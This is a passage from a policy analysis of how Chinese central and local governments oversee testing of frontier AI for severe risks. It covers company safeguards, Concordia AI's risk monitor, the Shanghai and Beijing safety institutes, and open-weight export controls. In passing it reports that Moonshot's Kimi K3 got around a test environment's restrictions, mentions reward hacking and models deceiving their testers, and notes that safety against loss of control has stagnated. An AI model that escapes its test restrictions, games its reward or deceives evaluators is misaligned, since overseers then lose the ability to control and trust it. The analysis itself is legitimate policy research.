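- **Moonshot.** In August 2026 its Kimi K3 model got around the restrictions of a test environment run by the UK's AI Security Institute. By late October the company had taken steps to curb the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.
- **DeepSeek.** The company has described how it reduces "reward hacking", in which an agent finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task. This is relevant to control, but it does not measure whether a model could help someone make a weapon.
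- **Alibaba.** It keeps some of its models closed, which limits misuse. Leaders of Chinese AI companies told Graylin that this was a business decision.

*AI Safety in China #25* points out that the documents Zhipu and MiniMax published for investors as part of their stock market listings also show how the companies present safety. But companies writing for investors have to disclose risks to their business, which are not the same as risks to the public.

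### What independent testers found

Concordia AI runs its own monitor of severe risks, so its results do not depend on what developers choose to publish. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the monitor in July, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes in the tests may account for part of the rise.

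Even so, the direction of change since earlier results is worrying. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines", which give early warning, and "red lines", which no model should cross. The laboratory's tests that summer found no model beyond a red line, but could not rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. These thresholds differ from those used for the newer results, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

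*AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank evaluated coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it thought such an event was unlikely to happen soon.

CAICT also runs safety evaluations that companies register for, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A developer that expects a bad result can choose not to register, so the scheme is least useful for the developers whose models most need testing.

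The stakes are higher for open models, and most of the capable ones are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK institute that the cyber abilities of leading open models are four to seven months behind those of the best closed ones. By that estimate, a hacking skill that first appeared in a closed American model in January would be free to download between May and August, and nobody could withdraw it after that.

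### Safety institutes in Shanghai and Beijing

Local governments' promotion of AI has produced some of China's best capacity for testing models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains large models itself, which Triolo argues gives it expertise that outside testers cannot easily acquire. Its OpenCompass platform runs hundreds of benchmarks on open and closed models. A separate programme studies trustworthy AI, interpretability and the safety of AI in science and robotics.

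The institutes in Beijing do more of the conceptual work. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance develops standards for evaluation and ways for countries to cooperate. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, led by the researcher Zeng Yi, has built a set of tests that covers autonomous agents and catastrophic risks.

These bodies are not purely city institutions. Triolo describes the Shanghai laboratory as government-supported but does not distinguish city from central funding, and Tsinghua is a national university. But cities that sought AI talent have also attracted people who study AI's dangers, and Shanghai's AI subsidies also cover testing platforms.

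None of this gives the institutes authority over developers. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand to see a model from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Zhipu before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. The laboratory also competes with the companies it might test, which gives them good reason to refuse it access to unreleased models and gives the public some reason to doubt its findings about them.

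Central bodies have not filled the gap. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the CAC, MIIT, the NDRC, the police, the army and three other ministries among the Chinese agencies involved in advanced AI. It argues that in both China and the United States, the bodies with authority lack the specialised capacity to evaluate the most capable models. In China, this split between the bodies with authority and those with expertise looks like fragmented authoritarianism in its original form, and most of the fragmentation is again at the centre.

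### Can a city weaken a duty that does not exist?

Two of the four conditions for the weakening claim hold more clearly for severe risks than for any other area of safety. First, a developer's home city gains from the developer's growth, while most of the harm would fall elsewhere. More of that gain now comes from foreign customers, who provide a rising share of Chinese developers' revenue, according to Graylin. Second, the expected punishment is small, because officials can hardly be punished for failing to enforce advice.

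A city's incentives to promote AI can weaken central oversight only if the city is responsible for carrying it out. Coal-mine inspectors, for example, were legally required to close dangerous shafts and could fail to do so. No provincial office appears to have a general duty to test whether a model can help with a bioweapon, so the city governments of Beijing and Hangzhou have no such duty to neglect. A local government could still press a company to release a model sooner, and the company might listen, but this would influence a private decision rather than weaken central oversight.

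There is a little evidence on whether such pressure works. Zhipu has many local-government shareholders, so their impatience should have had some effect, yet the company delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights. A single delay at one company is weak evidence, especially since customers could already pay to use the model.

The central government's own aims explain the limited duties more directly. The framework that describes models deceiving their testers also puts innovation first. Singer and Sheehan report that after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, central leaders encouraged local governments to speed up the use of AI in critical infrastructure. In that instance the pressure came from the centre, which is the reverse of what the weakening claim assumes.

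Competition with the United States has the same effect. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in developing the most advanced AI. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Xi and President Trump met in Washington that month and agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow development.

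Several of Graylin's contacts blamed American chip controls for weak testing, saying that developers short of computing power will test less thoroughly. They are probably partly right, but they also wanted the controls lifted, and testing a model usually takes far less computing power than training it.

A government competing in AI can still regulate it firmly if it expects a long contest, because a delay of a few months then matters less. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, argues that Beijing sees AI as a decade-long contest. She thinks this explains why it has tightened regulation and been willing to slow the release of models.

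Central agencies will decide whether China's most capable models can be released openly, and they may restrict them to protect a technological advantage more than to prevent harm. In July 2026 Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that central authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, while company leaders told Graylin that nobody in government had pressed them to stop releasing their weights openly. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, judged in August that the leadership had not decided how to balance openness and control. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, predicted in October that the strongest models would not stay freely downloadable. New export controls followed that month, but Concordia AI judged that they would not end open releases.

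### Could localities keep duties off the books?

A defender of the weakening claim can reply that the argument so far takes the centre's duties as given. If provinces and cities help decide which duties the centre adopts, those duties could be thin because of local promotion. Coal mining would then be a poor comparison, because local officials there resisted an existing law, whereas with AI they would have helped prevent one from being adopted.

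Local leaders have a motive to resist testing for dangerous capabilities. Graylin reports that their superiors judge them on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation and social stability. Testing improves none of the first three, and it counts toward stability only if someone believes a disaster is likely. Companies can also make their case directly, since Graylin's contacts often described access to city and provincial leaders as the most valuable thing a local government provides. Developers already find existing rules burdensome, and a party secretary who sits on the Politburo, as Beijing's and Shanghai's usually do, can take that complaint to the country's top leaders.

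The provincial AI plans that preceded the national plan are a precedent for local influence, but their purpose was to promote an industry. When the CAC softened a safety rule in its 2023 regulation on generative AI, the recorded pressure came from scholars and companies, not local governments.

The clearest sign of influence from outside the central agencies points toward stricter rules. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a new group on AI safety standards. His deputies come from central bodies, including the national emergency response centre, CAICT and an institute of the police ministry. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". Zhou may favour tests that his own laboratory is well placed to run, and he does not speak for Shanghai's government, but his role gives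 a laboratory from the city most eager to promote AI some influence over safety standards.

So the reply is plausible, but it rests more on motive and access than on any recorded act. The AI legislation under study could provide better evidence. Chinese legislators normally ask provinces to comment on a draft. If a proposal for compulsory testing disappeared after provinces with large developers objected, that would strongly support the reply.

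If such a duty became law, the CAC could give the first review to provincial offices, as it does with chatbots. The developer's home city would then gain if the model passed, bear little of the harm from a mistake and hold part of the power to enforce the rule. A lenient review would also be harder to catch than it is with a chatbot, because an official in Beijing would need access to the model, a team of specialists and probably several weeks to check whether it could help with a cyberattack.
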